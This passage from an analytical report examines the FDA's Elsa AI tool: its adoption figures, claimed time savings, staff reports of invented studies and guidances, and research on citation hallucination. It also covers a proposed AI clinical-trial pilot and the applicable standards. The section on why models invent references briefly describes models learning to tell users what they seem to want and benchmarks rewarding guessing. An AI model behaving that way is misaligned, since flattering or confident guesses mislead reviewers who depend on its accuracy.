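| December 2025 | More than 70% of staff | Voluntary use of Elsa, frequency not given | FDA, citing internal data |
| While Makary was commissioner | 90% of reviewers | Use of Elsa, frequency not given | Makary |
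| April 2026 | More than 80% of the agency | Adoption of generative AI, frequency not given | Walsh |

Government Executive does not report how often these people used AI or who counted them. The FDA probably used its own login records, as it may have done for the "internal agency data" behind the December figure, and no outside body appears to have checked either number. If the agency counted everyone who had ever opened one of the tools, the adoption rate could be 80% even if only one employee in ten used AI on a typical day. A high number also suited the occasion, because Google supplies the FDA with both Gemini and cloud services. *Welcome to the agentic era* (Dahut, 2026), a post by the head of Google's public sector business, confirms that Walsh took part in a session at the event but gives no usage figure.

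Walsh contrasted the 80% with about 1% in early 2025. The growth is large, but the earlier figure was for people who "regularly" used generative AI, which may be a stricter test than adoption. Most employees also had no agency-wide tool then, so the 1% reflects what the FDA had provided at least as much as what its staff wanted.

Walsh's figure of 6,000 weekly users in June 2025 is the earliest for Elsa itself and the most informative. If the agency had about 16,000 employees then, a little under 40% of them used Elsa each week. That is a high share for a tool's first month, though some people were surely just trying it out. The 70% reported in December suggests that Elsa kept spreading, but we can't tell by how much without a comparable weekly figure. The ten-point rise from December to April is even weaker evidence of Elsa's spread, because the later figure could include people who used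 only ChatGPT.

Staff cuts gave FDA employees a strong reason to try tools that might save time. HHS dismissed about 3,500 of them in April 2025, two months before Elsa's launch, and began rehiring some in May. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The agency says that using Elsa is voluntary, but a reviewer who has taken over a departed colleague's files may feel there is little choice. This pressure could plausibly explain part of the growth in Elsa's use, but nobody seems to have surveyed staff about it. The cuts also left fewer people to check what Elsa produces.

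### How much time it saves

*FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported Makary's best-known claim about Elsa, from the launch video. He said a reviewer had told him that a task which used to take two to three days "now takes six minutes". Assuming eight-hour days, that would make the work 160 to 240 times as fast. Makary did not name the task, and the six minutes may cover only the wait for Elsa's answer. If the reviewer then spent a day checking it, Elsa would still save a substantial one to two days, but the speedup would be much smaller.

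Walsh gave a similar example, saying that in early pilots AI had in some cases cut administrative tasks from 10 days to 20 minutes. The 10 days may include time a document spent waiting on someone's desk. If so, most of the saving came from removing the wait, and a simpler change of procedure might have achieved it too. The phrase "in some cases" also suggests that these were the best results, so an average would be more useful.

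Eglovitch reports that, according to Tiffany Branch, who directs the FDA's management office, AI tools help the agency process Freedom of Information Act requests for government records "85% more efficiently". This could mean that each request takes 85% less time, so staff handle almost seven times as many per hour. Or it could mean that staff handle 85% more requests per hour, which cuts the time per request by 46%. In the second case, the growth in requests, which Branch put at 20% a year from a base of 12,000, would offset the gain in less than four years. Branch did not specify whether Elsa was among the tools.

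Makary predicted to reporters that AI would cut the filing period, the 60 days in which the FDA decides whether an application is complete enough to review, to "a matter of minutes". Walsh thought that safety studies that take the agency's Sentinel monitoring programme three to four weeks might be produced in real time. Makary also said the FDA would save at least $120 million a year, but from merging its computer systems rather than from Elsa.

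The FDA has not published how it measured any of these savings. A fair test would give similar tasks to reviewers with and without Elsa, time them until they had a correct answer, and include tasks on which Elsa was no help. It would also need to account for the share of review time each task takes. If summarising documents takes a tenth of a reviewer's time, even instant, perfect summaries would save at most 10% of that time.

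## Reports that Elsa invents studies, and how its answers are checked

Elsa saves less time when staff have to check and correct more of its output. On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the launch, CNN's Sarah Owermohle reported that the tool was making up studies. AI researchers say a language model is hallucinating when it presents false information as fact, for example by citing a study that does not exist.

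### What staff reported

CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three described Elsa as helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it had invented studies or misrepresented real research. Futurism wrote that all six warned about made-up studies, which overstates CNN's report.

One employee told CNN that Elsa "hallucinates confidently", so anything staff lacked time to double-check was unreliable. Another complained of losing time to the "heightened vigilance" the tool required. Some employees tested Elsa with questions they could check, such as how many drugs of a certain class the FDA had approved for children. It gave wrong answers and produced an apology when they corrected it. Elsa also lacked access to many of the documents that reviewers use, so its answers to such questions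 were often guesses.

The staff who had spoken to RAPS in June were also divided. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, reported that two senior officials had asked Elsa who ran the agency. It named Robert Califf as commissioner and Stacy Amin as chief counsel. Califf was still commissioner in April 2024, when the model's knowledge ended, so that answer was out of date. But Amin had left in 2021, so the cut-off date does not explain that error. The reviewer who found only "two minor mistakes" had a better experience, probably because Elsa was answering from test reports the reviewer had uploaded.

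A different reviewer said in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* that Elsa invented FDA guidances, the documents in which the agency explains its expectations to companies. One was so believable that colleagues searched the FDA's network for it. The reviewer stopped using Elsa to draft company letters that cite guidance. Another employee asked Elsa for a link to a passage of law they knew existed and got a broken one.

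These accounts come from about a dozen anonymous people, some of whom may have spoken to more than one outlet. The accounts are good evidence that Elsa invented references in its first weeks, but they cannot show how often it did so. Staff with complaints may also have been more willing to talk to reporters.

### The FDA's replies

In June, Jeremy Walsh told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff use it to work on documents, because it has to cite them. RAPS changed its headline after he clarified that the ordinary model could still hallucinate. In July, Walsh told CNN that Elsa was "no different" from other language models and could "potentially hallucinate", according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Futurism also credits Walsh with the remark, but Gizmodo attributes it to Makary. Walsh added that more detailed questions could reduce the problem and that employees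 "don't have to use" Elsa if they find no value in it.

Makary told CNN, "I have not heard those specific concerns," and stressed that using Elsa and taking the training for it were voluntary, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). A more combative official statement said that CNN had relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version, and that the only thing hallucinating was CNN's reporting. Gizmodo asked the FDA what CNN had got wrong and received no answer.

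These replies are hard to reconcile, because the statement treats the reports as false while Walsh accepted that Elsa could behave as they described. About a week later, an HHS spokesperson told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training. Old versions of Elsa might explain some of the errors, but the agency did not say which version CNN's sources had used or what had changed since.

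Officials also disagreed about what Elsa was for. Makary told CNN that most staff used it for its "organization abilities", which included finding studies, a task in which an invented study does damage. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had told Congress that his department was already using AI to speed up drug approvals. If reviewers rely on Elsa to approve drugs faster, its errors can affect their work.

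Because using Elsa is voluntary, employees who distrust it can avoid it. That does little to protect a company whose reviewer uses it, or a manager who signs a memo without knowing which parts Elsa wrote.

### Why language models invent references

A reference has a predictable form: surnames, a title, a journal, a year and page numbers. A model trained on thousands of papers about liver injury has learned this form. It can combine the names of researchers in the field with a plausible title and a suitable journal, and the reference will look right even if nobody wrote the paper.

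Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucination persists because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 100 questions where a guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that always guesses scores about 10 and one that always answers "I don't know" scores zero. If the test deducted three points for each wrong answer, the guesser would score about −260, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 75%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to score the main tests so that a wrong answer counts for less than "I don't know".

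*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two further explanations. The first is a mathematical proof that every language model must hallucinate on some possible questions, though errors need not be common on the questions FDA staff ask. The second is that people rate a model's answers later in training and tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model may learn to say what the user seems to want. A reviewer could prompt such an answer by asking for studies showing that a drug harms the liver.

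### How often it happens

Several studies in 2026 measured false references from commercial models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for references in four fields, including biomedicine, and looked for them in three scholarly databases. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) had two specialists check references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. The models in both studies worked from memory. Two other studies let models search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited web addresses worked. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) asked models for the full publication details of 931 real papers.

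| Study | Models | Web search | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naser | 10 | No | 69,557 references | 11.4% to 56.8% not found, depending on the model |
| Seifi and Seyfi | 3 | No | 300 references | 28.3% invented, 55% with at least one error |
| Rao and colleagues | 10 | Yes | Over 23,000 web addresses | 3% to 13% had probably never existed |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | 3 | Yes | 2,793 reference entries | 49.1% with at least one wrong detail |

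The percentages measure different things, and a wrong page number is much less serious than an invented trial. The rates with web search look lower, but they are only loosely comparable with the others. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that 14% to 95% of their references were invalid, with no consistent improvement from online search.

Models are particularly weak on recent work. All ten models Naser tested invented references more often when he asked for recent papers than when he asked for classic ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The models Rao and Callison-Burch tested were 27.7 points less accurate on recent papers than on famous ones, even though the models could search. FDA reviewers often need new or obscure studies, so a test on well-known papers would overstate how well a tool works for them.

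A newer model can invent more references than an older one. In Naser's test, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8% of its references, compared with 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. The FDA therefore cannot assume that replacing Claude with Gemini in Elsa either reduced or increased the number of false citations.

None of these studies tested Elsa, and AI companies have since released stronger models, so the results do not measure Elsa's error rate. They do show that the problem continued in models newer than those of mid-2025, when the FDA's staff first complained.

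### What retrieval and automatic checks can fix

Even with a document library that gives it real passages to cite, Elsa may cite a source for a claim the source does not support, or leave out a sentence that should have worried the reviewer. Walsh's claim that the library makes hallucination impossible is therefore too strong.

Software can catch many references that don't exist. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each web address and looks for archived copies of the page. The share of confirmed broken links fell below 1% for all three, from 16.0% in the worst case. But the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits or required payment. A smaller model used the tool badly and kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

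Invented guidances would be even simpler to check for. The FDA has a complete list of its guidance documents, so ordinary software could flag any title Elsa cites that is not on it. The FDA has not disclosed whether Elsa does this.

Checking that a source exists is much easier than checking that it supports the claim, because a search can expose an invented study but may not reveal that a real study's findings were misreported. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that almost all of the agents' citations were real, but that 15.9% of the real ones did not support the statements they were cited for. Another language model judged this from titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support deeper in some papers. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to relevant pages can give readers false confidence.

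The documents themselves may also contain false references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers. They found that one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, AI is probably the main reason for the rise, but the researchers also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research). If a company's submission contains such a reference, Elsa could repeat it and correctly cite the submission as its source.

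### A memo with 40 citations

Even a low error rate can make a false citation likely in a long document. If each citation has a probability p of being false and the errors are independent, a document with n citations has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one false citation. With an assumed error rate of 2% and 40 citations, that chance is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

| Share of citations that are false | Chance of at least one in a memo with 40 |
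|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 18% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 87% |

To keep the chance below 5%, no more than about one citation in 780 could be false. But errors tend to cluster. In Seifi and Seyfi's study, one model invented none of its references on one topic and 90% on another. For the same average error rate, clustering would leave more memos without errors and put several errors in some of the others.

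If one of the 40 citations is false, a reviewer who spot-checks ten at random has a 75% chance of missing it. Checking all 40 and catching nine out of ten false ones would reduce the 55% chance of at least one false citation to about 8%. At five minutes per citation, that would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The reviewer in Makary's story, whose task went from two or three days to six minutes, would still save a good deal of time, but the check would take much longer than the six minutes.

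### People as the safeguard

The FDA relies mainly on its staff to catch Elsa's mistakes. At launch, the tool displayed a notice that it could make mistakes and that users should verify its answers. When the FDA released Elsa 4.0 in May 2026, it said that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". The agency did not explain how they do this or how many errors they find.

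Walsh had argued in June 2025 that FDA staff are "really brilliant people" who notice when something is wrong, and that many of them see a document before the agency releases it. But experts are more likely to notice a claim that contradicts what they know than an invented reference, which may support a true claim and name a real researcher. Having more readers adds little protection if each assumes that someone else has checked the references. Naser cites an audit of conference papers in which several expert reviewers had missed false references. HHS had a similar problem in May 2025, when a report by Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again commission cited at least seven studies that did not exist. There is no evidence that anyone used Elsa to write that report.

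People also tend to follow a computer's advice even when they could see for themselves that it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists had the image in front of them, whereas an FDA reviewer has to find the study, but reviewers usually have more time. Nobody has run a similar experiment with Elsa.

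Staff may also misjudge how much time they save. Gizmodo mentions a study in which programmers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The study used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the study is still a good reason to time reviewers instead of asking for their impressions.

One of Athni's concerns is that reviewers who let Elsa summarise the evidence will read fewer original studies and may gradually lose the judgement they need to notice its errors. Some evidence for this comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain part of the drop. The FDA could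 reduce the risk by having reviewers regularly assess some evidence without Elsa, which would also give it a baseline for measuring the tool's accuracy.

These checks take staff time, and the FDA is short of staff. Nathan Downing, a lawyer who advises companies on FDA matters, told Bilodeau in November 2026 that the shortage was unlikely to end soon. It is also unclear who is responsible for the checks. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, still called AI a top priority. But after Makary, Walsh and Mantha left, Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategist, said it was unclear who led and governed the agency's AI work.

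### Errors that spread

In 2025 a false answer from Elsa usually stayed in one employee's chat unless that person copied it elsewhere. Athni warns that errors could spread further now that the FDA is connecting Elsa to HALO, its platform of combined databases.

Suppose Elsa wrongly summarizes a study as showing that a drug does not harm the liver. A reviewer misses the mistake and saves the summary in the agency's files. A year later, a colleague assessing a similar drug asks Elsa about liver damage, and the search retrieves the summary. Elsa's new answer cites a real FDA document that contains the claim, so the answer would pass an automatic check. The colleague would find the mistake only by reading the original study.

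The FDA could make this less likely by labelling text that Elsa wrote, linking it to the original evidence, and excluding unverified summaries from later searches. It has not published a rule on any of these steps.

### No public test of the current version

The reports of invented studies concern Elsa's first weeks. The FDA has since changed the tool substantially, including its main language model, so they are not evidence of how Elsa 4.0 performs. But the agency's announcement of Elsa 4.0 contains no accuracy figures, and no independent test of that or any later version appears to have been published by early December 2026. Wagner's 2026 article *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* still relies on the July 2025 reports when it discusses hallucination. The lack of newer complaints may mean that Elsa has improved, that staff have learned to avoid its weak points,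 or that reporters have stopped covering the problem.

The FDA could easily test Elsa by giving it questions from completed reviews and having experts count the citations that don't exist, the citations that don't support the claim, and the important facts it left out. The test would need to be fairly large. If the experts checked 300 citations and found no false ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the usual 95% confidence limit, 3 ÷ 300). At that rate, a memo with 40 citations would have a 33% chance of containing at least one false citation. The FDA would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

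### Whether any drug decision was affected

No public source identifies a drug that the FDA approved, rejected or delayed because of an error by Elsa. *FDA's Elsa AI Tool Fabricates Studies, Raising Drug Approval Safety Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes the reports as an incident but describes only potential harm. AI wrote the entry's text, and the OECD says the text does not represent its official views.

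An invented study is unlikely to decide an approval by itself, because the main evidence is the sponsor's trial data, which FDA statisticians analyse directly. The more realistic dangers seem to be that a faulty summary causes reviewers to miss a side effect, or that the FDA writes to a company asking it to follow guidance that does not exist.

Outsiders would have trouble detecting such an error, since the FDA does not routinely disclose which parts of a review Elsa helped to write. Wagner suggests that companies might cite the agency's use of AI when they appeal against unfavourable decisions, but he names no case. Appeals would also reveal only some of the mistakes, because a company has much more reason to check a study that the FDA cites against its drug than one that makes the drug look safe.

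## The proposed wider pilot and the standards for AI in it

The wider pilot would test AI that drug companies use in early-phase trials, whereas Elsa is the FDA's own tool. The FDA proposed the pilot in April 2026 and planned to choose the trials by August. By early December, it had apparently not published the selection criteria or a list of participants.

### What the FDA proposed

The FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), docket number FDA-2026-N-4390, lists eight possible uses of AI, with only a few words on each. AI might help sponsors find patients, decide how quickly to raise the dose, monitor safety, adapt a trial while it runs, and decide earlier whether to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2. It might also help them assess biomarkers, select patients by biomarker, and check that an endpoint measures what it should.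 Biomarkers are biological measurements, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that indicate disease or a response to treatment.

Some of these uses are much riskier than others. Software that overlooks a suitable patient slightly delays enrollment, while software that recommends too high a dose may injure the next patients. The FDA asked whether to prioritize certain uses, and whether to focus on particular diseases or kinds of trial, such as first-in-human studies.

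The pilot would recruit sponsors that are running or planning early-phase trials. Their products would have to fall under the FDA's drug centre, its centre for biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies, or its Oncology Center of Excellence. A software company or hospital that isn't a sponsor would presumably have to partner with one to take part.

The FDA asked what criteria it should use to select "sponsors, trials, or technologies", and how to include organisations of different sizes and levels of AI experience. Large companies with established AI teams could probably start soonest, but their success would be poor evidence that a ten-person biotech company could do the same.

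The agency also wanted advice on how long the pilot should last, what technical infrastructure it would need, and what role patient groups should play in overseeing the AI. Almost every feature of the pilot was therefore undecided, although the FDA promised a launch "this summer" in *Agency unveils real-time trial proofs-of-concept and upcoming pilot program*.

### How to tell whether the pilot worked

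The FDA asked how to measure speed, the quality of decisions, participants' safety and the AI's performance. It suggested measuring speed by the time a trial takes to start, enrol patients or finish, and by the gap between the end of Phase 1 and the start of Phase 2. It also asked how to assess whether decisions made with AI agree with those made in the traditional way.

Agreement between the AI and a sponsor's usual committee is a weak test on its own, because an AI that always agrees saves the sponsor some time at most. If they disagree about whether to continue with a drug, it may not be clear which was right until the end of Phase 3. The FDA also asked how to measure a reduction in late-stage failures, which would take years for the same reason.

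The agency mentioned three possible comparators: past trials, trials running at the same time without AI, and simulations. Past trials are easy to use, but hospitals and treatments change, so a trial in 2026 may be faster for reasons unrelated to AI. Concurrent trials avoid this problem but test different drugs in different patients, and sponsors that volunteer for an AI pilot may be better organised than those that don't. A simulation can put the same simulated patients through both methods, but it includes only the problems its designers thought of.

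A small pilot would also be unlikely to detect a time saving unless it was large. Suppose the pause between Phase 1 and Phase 2 averages 12 months, with a standard deviation of eight months across trials. With ten pilot trials and ten comparison trials, the standard error of the difference is 8 × √(2/10), or about 3.6 months. AI would have to shorten the pause by about ten months (2.8 × 3.6), from 12 months to two, for the pilot to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

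For tasks such as finding side effects, comparing the AI with the usual method within the same trial would be more informative than comparing separate trials. Both methods would be tested on the same serious events in the same patients, so differences between trials would matter less. The two proof-of-concept trials already allow such a comparison.

### The NIST framework and the draft credibility guidance

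The FDA said two sets of standards would apply. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and meant for every industry. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (describe what the system is for and whom it could harm), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results).

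The FDA summarises the framework's principles in seven terms: valid, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, privacy-protective and fair. For software that looks for side effects, "valid" would mean finding real ones, and "explainable" might mean showing the sentence in the doctor's note that led to an alert. "Fair" would mean working about as well for a patient whose notes are short or partly in Spanish as for anyone else.

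The framework doesn't set minimum performance levels. A sponsor could follow all four functions and still use software that misses one side effect in five, if it had measured the problem and decided to accept it. The principles can also conflict. For example, testing fairness across ethnic groups requires sensitive data that a sponsor might otherwise not collect.

The other standard is more specific. In the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, credibility means trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, supported by evidence. A model can therefore be credible for one task and not for another, even in the same trial. The draft has seven steps:

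1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence the sponsor will consider.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Write a plan for testing the model.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

Risk in the third step combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong. In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every patient used to spend 24 hours in hospital after a dose. If a model alone decides who can go home, both ratings are high, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug, but staff also measure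 a sample from each batch. The consequence is still high, but the influence is low, so the risk is medium.

The draft excludes drug discovery and AI that only makes a company's work more efficient, provided it doesn't affect patients' safety or the reliability of a study. Some of the pilot's proposed uses are close to that boundary. Software that sorts a list of potential participants might be exempt, but if it systematically overlooked older patients, it could change the trial's results.

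The guidance still appears to be a draft. The request for information called it a draft in April 2026, and the HHS guidance database still listed it as one in July. The FDA drug centre's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* gives only the January 2025 version. A final version would not be legally binding either, but it would give companies a firmer idea of what reviewers expect.

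The same page lists the ten principles in *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026), which the FDA developed with the European Medicines Agency. They apply to AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage from laboratory studies to monitoring after approval. They are a step towards common international expectations, but the 2025 draft is more useful to a sponsor deciding how to test a particular model.

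### Testing a model that flags serious side effects

Suppose a sponsor wants a language model to read participants' health records every night and flag serious side effects. The sponsor's question for the first step might be, "Has this patient had a serious adverse event since the last check?" With this wording, the investigator still decides whether the drug caused the event.

For the second step, the sponsor could use the model as an extra check, while research coordinators still read charts and ask patients about their health. Or the model could replace that search, so that coordinators look only at the charts it flags. The same software would have a different risk rating in each case.

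| | Extra check | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| If the model misses an event | A coordinator may still find it | Probably nobody looks |
| Model influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | Medium | High |

The consequence is the same in both columns because the FDA wants sponsors to rate it regardless of the model's role. A missed case of liver failure is equally dangerous however the model is used. These ratings follow the FDA's examples but are matters of judgement, and the agency encourages sponsors to discuss them with it early.

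In the fourth step, the sponsor plans its tests. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for a long list of details, including the model's structure, the data used to develop it and how the sponsor tracks new versions. If the sponsor started from a model that another developer had trained, the FDA also wants to know which dataset that developer used. A sponsor using a commercial language model would have difficulty providing this, because AI companies rarely disclose their training data in detail. The FDA would probably have to accept more extensive testing instead, or few sponsors could use the most capable models.

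The test records should come from patients whose data was not used to develop the model, ideally at a different hospital system. The sponsor also needs reliable answers to compare with the model's. It could have two doctors independently read each complete chart and a third settle any disagreements.

The number of serious events in the test matters more than the number of patients. If the model finds 190 of 200 events, its sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. If it finds 38 of 40, the estimate is the same but the interval is 83% to 99%, so the model might be missing one event in six. In TRAVERSE, 33 patients had suffered a serious event by March 2025. A trial of that size would supply too few events for a convincing test, so the sponsor would need charts from several trials.

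If people work with the model, the FDA wants sponsors to evaluate "the performance of the human-AI team", not just the model. Suppose the model finds 95% of events and a coordinator's ordinary search finds 80%. If the model were added to that search, the two together would find 99%, provided their misses are independent (1 − 0.05 × 0.20). If the model replaced the search, it would find at most 95%. If coordinators then wrongly dismissed one in ten of its real alerts, the team would find only 85.5% of events (0.95 × 0.90), a loss that testing the model alone would not reveal.

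The fifth and sixth steps are to run the tests and report the results and any departures from the plan. If one hospital withdrew its charts, for example, the sponsor would have to disclose this and explain how it affected the results.

Finally, the sponsor and the FDA decide whether the model is good enough. If it missed most events that other hospitals had treated, for example, the sponsor could have coordinators telephone every patient weekly, which would add evidence and reduce the model's influence. The sponsor could also improve the model with more data, try a different kind of model, or give up on this use.

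The draft fits a live trial less well than a finished one. The FDA notes it usually assesses AI on locked data from a single point in time, whereas this model would read new notes every night and might change during the trial. The draft recommends continued monitoring and repeating some tests after a change, but its detailed advice on this is about manufacturing. A sponsor could adapt that advice by keeping a fixed set of test charts and running every new version on them before use.

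### What companies and researchers asked for

One of the almost 240 comments came from FasterCures, part of the nonprofit Milken Institute (2026), which submitted its comment on 29 May, the original deadline. FasterCures is interested in bringing research to community health settings, which the FDA's question about including different kinds of organisation did not specifically mention. Al-Faruque describes three other comments in detail, from PhRMA, BIO and the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy.

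All three wanted the FDA to be clearer about the pilot's purpose or scope. Duke-Margolis could not tell what regulatory gap the pilot was supposed to close. BIO was unsure whether the main aim was real-time reporting or AI, and suggested a public workshop. PhRMA wanted a separate discussion about real-time trials.

Their confusion was reasonable, because the request is about AI, but when the FDA (2026) extended the comment period, it asked people to put "RTCT-Response to RFI" in the subject line. BIO pointed out that AI is only one way to share data in real time. A sponsor could send the FDA fever readings using simple rules and no AI, or use AI to choose doses without sending the agency anything early. If a pilot introduced both AI and real-time sharing and trials ran faster, it would be hard to know which had helped.

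The answer to BIO's question about what "real time" means would also affect the results. If it means raw hospital records, the FDA might learn of a fever within a day or two. If it means data that a sponsor has checked and released, the FDA might not learn of the fever for weeks or months, but fewer reports would be wrong. Two sponsors could therefore both take part in a real-time pilot and produce results too different to compare sensibly. BIO also wanted the FDA to keep to its earlier statement that it did not expect to need patient-level data.

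BIO also asked whether a sponsor has to amend the protocol if an AI system recommends a lower dose, whether the protocol should disclose that the sponsor is using AI, and how the FDA would distinguish a tool that advises a doctor from one that acts by itself. Sponsors would need answers before enrolling patients, because changing a protocol during a trial takes time and may require a new review by the ethics board.

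PhRMA asked how the FDA would protect trade secrets. Protecting them could conflict with the agency's wish to share what it learns. A detailed account of how a sponsor used a model to choose doses might help other companies avoid mistakes, but it could also reveal that sponsor's plans for its drug. The FDA could publish error rates for each type of use without naming companies. But with only a handful of companies taking part, competitors might still guess which drug was involved.

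The request for information did not specify the pilot's length, but Duke-Margolis understood the FDA to be proposing three to six months and considered this too short. The agency had suggested at an industry event that sponsors could adapt projects already under way. This would save the time it takes to start a new trial, but Duke-Margolis wanted guidance on which parts of existing projects would be suitable. Patients in those trials would also have signed their consent forms before the sponsor planned to use AI in this way.

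Six months might be enough to find obvious faults in the software, but probably not to measure its accuracy well. If the pilot included ten trials with 30 patients each, and one patient in five had a serious event during that time, there would be 60 events. If the software found 57 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 86% to 98%. Measuring the pause between phases would take even longer, unless the FDA chose trials that were just finishing Phase 1.

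PhRMA demanded that the FDA apply "symmetric expectations" to its own AI. Officials had suggested that the agency might use AI in the pilot. If it did, PhRMA wanted it to document the credibility of its tools, control changes to them, and have a person review their output before it influenced a regulatory decision. The 2025 draft is for sponsors and other outside parties, so it does not require the FDA to do any of this.

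PhRMA's demand seems fair if the FDA's tools get the same exemptions as companies' tools. A missed side effect is equally harmful whether the mistake comes from the sponsor's software or the regulator's, although one could argue for stricter rules on companies because they profit when a drug looks good. If the FDA used Elsa to summarise signals from the pilot, PhRMA's standard would require it to test Elsa on that task and test it again after a change like the one from Claude to Gemini. FDA tools that only arrange meetings would be exempt, since the draft exempts comparable tools at companies.

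### Relying on one technology provider

In June 2026 Paradigm Health called itself "the sole technology provider" putting the FDA's real-time trials into operation. In its April announcement, the FDA named Paradigm but did not say whether the agency or the two sponsors chose it.

Using a single company makes sense for a first test because the FDA has to connect to only one system, and engineers can fix problems without negotiating with several competitors. But if the wider pilot also used only Paradigm, it would mostly test that company's product. The FDA might abandon a good idea because of poor software, and even a successful pilot would not prove that other systems were equally reliable. One faulty update could also affect every trial at once.

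Paradigm's commercial position is another problem. The company has advised the FDA on how to design the wider pilot and has published its own analysis of what sponsors want. Its experience is relevant, but the choices it comments on could affect how easily competitors can enter the market. If sponsors could take part only by using Paradigm's platform, they would have little power to negotiate its prices or privacy terms.

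A second provider could also help the FDA estimate how many events the software misses. Suppose two companies process the same charts. The first finds 40 real events and the second finds 36, including 32 that both find. The first company found 32 of the second's 36 events, or 89%. If it found the same share of all events, the total is about 45 (40 × 36 ÷ 32). Together the companies found 44, so both probably missed about one. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate of missed events would be too low if both systems failed on the same badly written notes, but the method would be much cheaper than having doctors read every chart.

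To make competition possible, the FDA would need to publish the format and content of its signals, so that any company could build software to send them. It could also require providers to pass the same test on the same charts. The request for information allows for this, since the FDA asked how to select technologies as well as sponsors and trials.

### Missed dates and new leaders

The FDA originally gave the public 30 days to comment. In late May, after receiving a request for more time, it extended the deadline from 29 May to 29 June. The selection criteria were due in July and the choice of participants in August, so the FDA had about a month at most to read the last comments and settle the basic questions they raised.

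The pilot also lost its main public advocates. By late July, Makary and Walsh had left and Kyle Diamantas had become acting commissioner. Bilodeau reported that Tala Fakhouri had doubts about who now led the agency's AI work. Her doubts deserve some weight because the 2025 draft guidance lists her as the drug centre's contact for questions about the document. The departures could have been especially disruptive for the wider pilot because the deputy chief medical officer was to coordinate it from the commissioner's office.

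There is no sign that the FDA met either date. Schell's chronological guide to the year's federal initiatives on clinical trials, published on 3 November, mentions the wider pilot only as a request for information. In late November, the FDA's web page on its actions to speed up clinical development did not mention the pilot. The page used "real-time" only to describe a telephone service that answers companies' questions about Phase 1 trials.

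The FDA does not appear to have cancelled the pilot. It may have postponed the pilot while dealing with the comments, or it may be talking to companies privately. The extended deadline, the departures and competing projects could all have contributed to the delay, but the agency has not explained it publicly. As of early December 2026, the wider pilot is best described as a proposal more than three months behind schedule.

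### The Expedited IND pilot is a different programme

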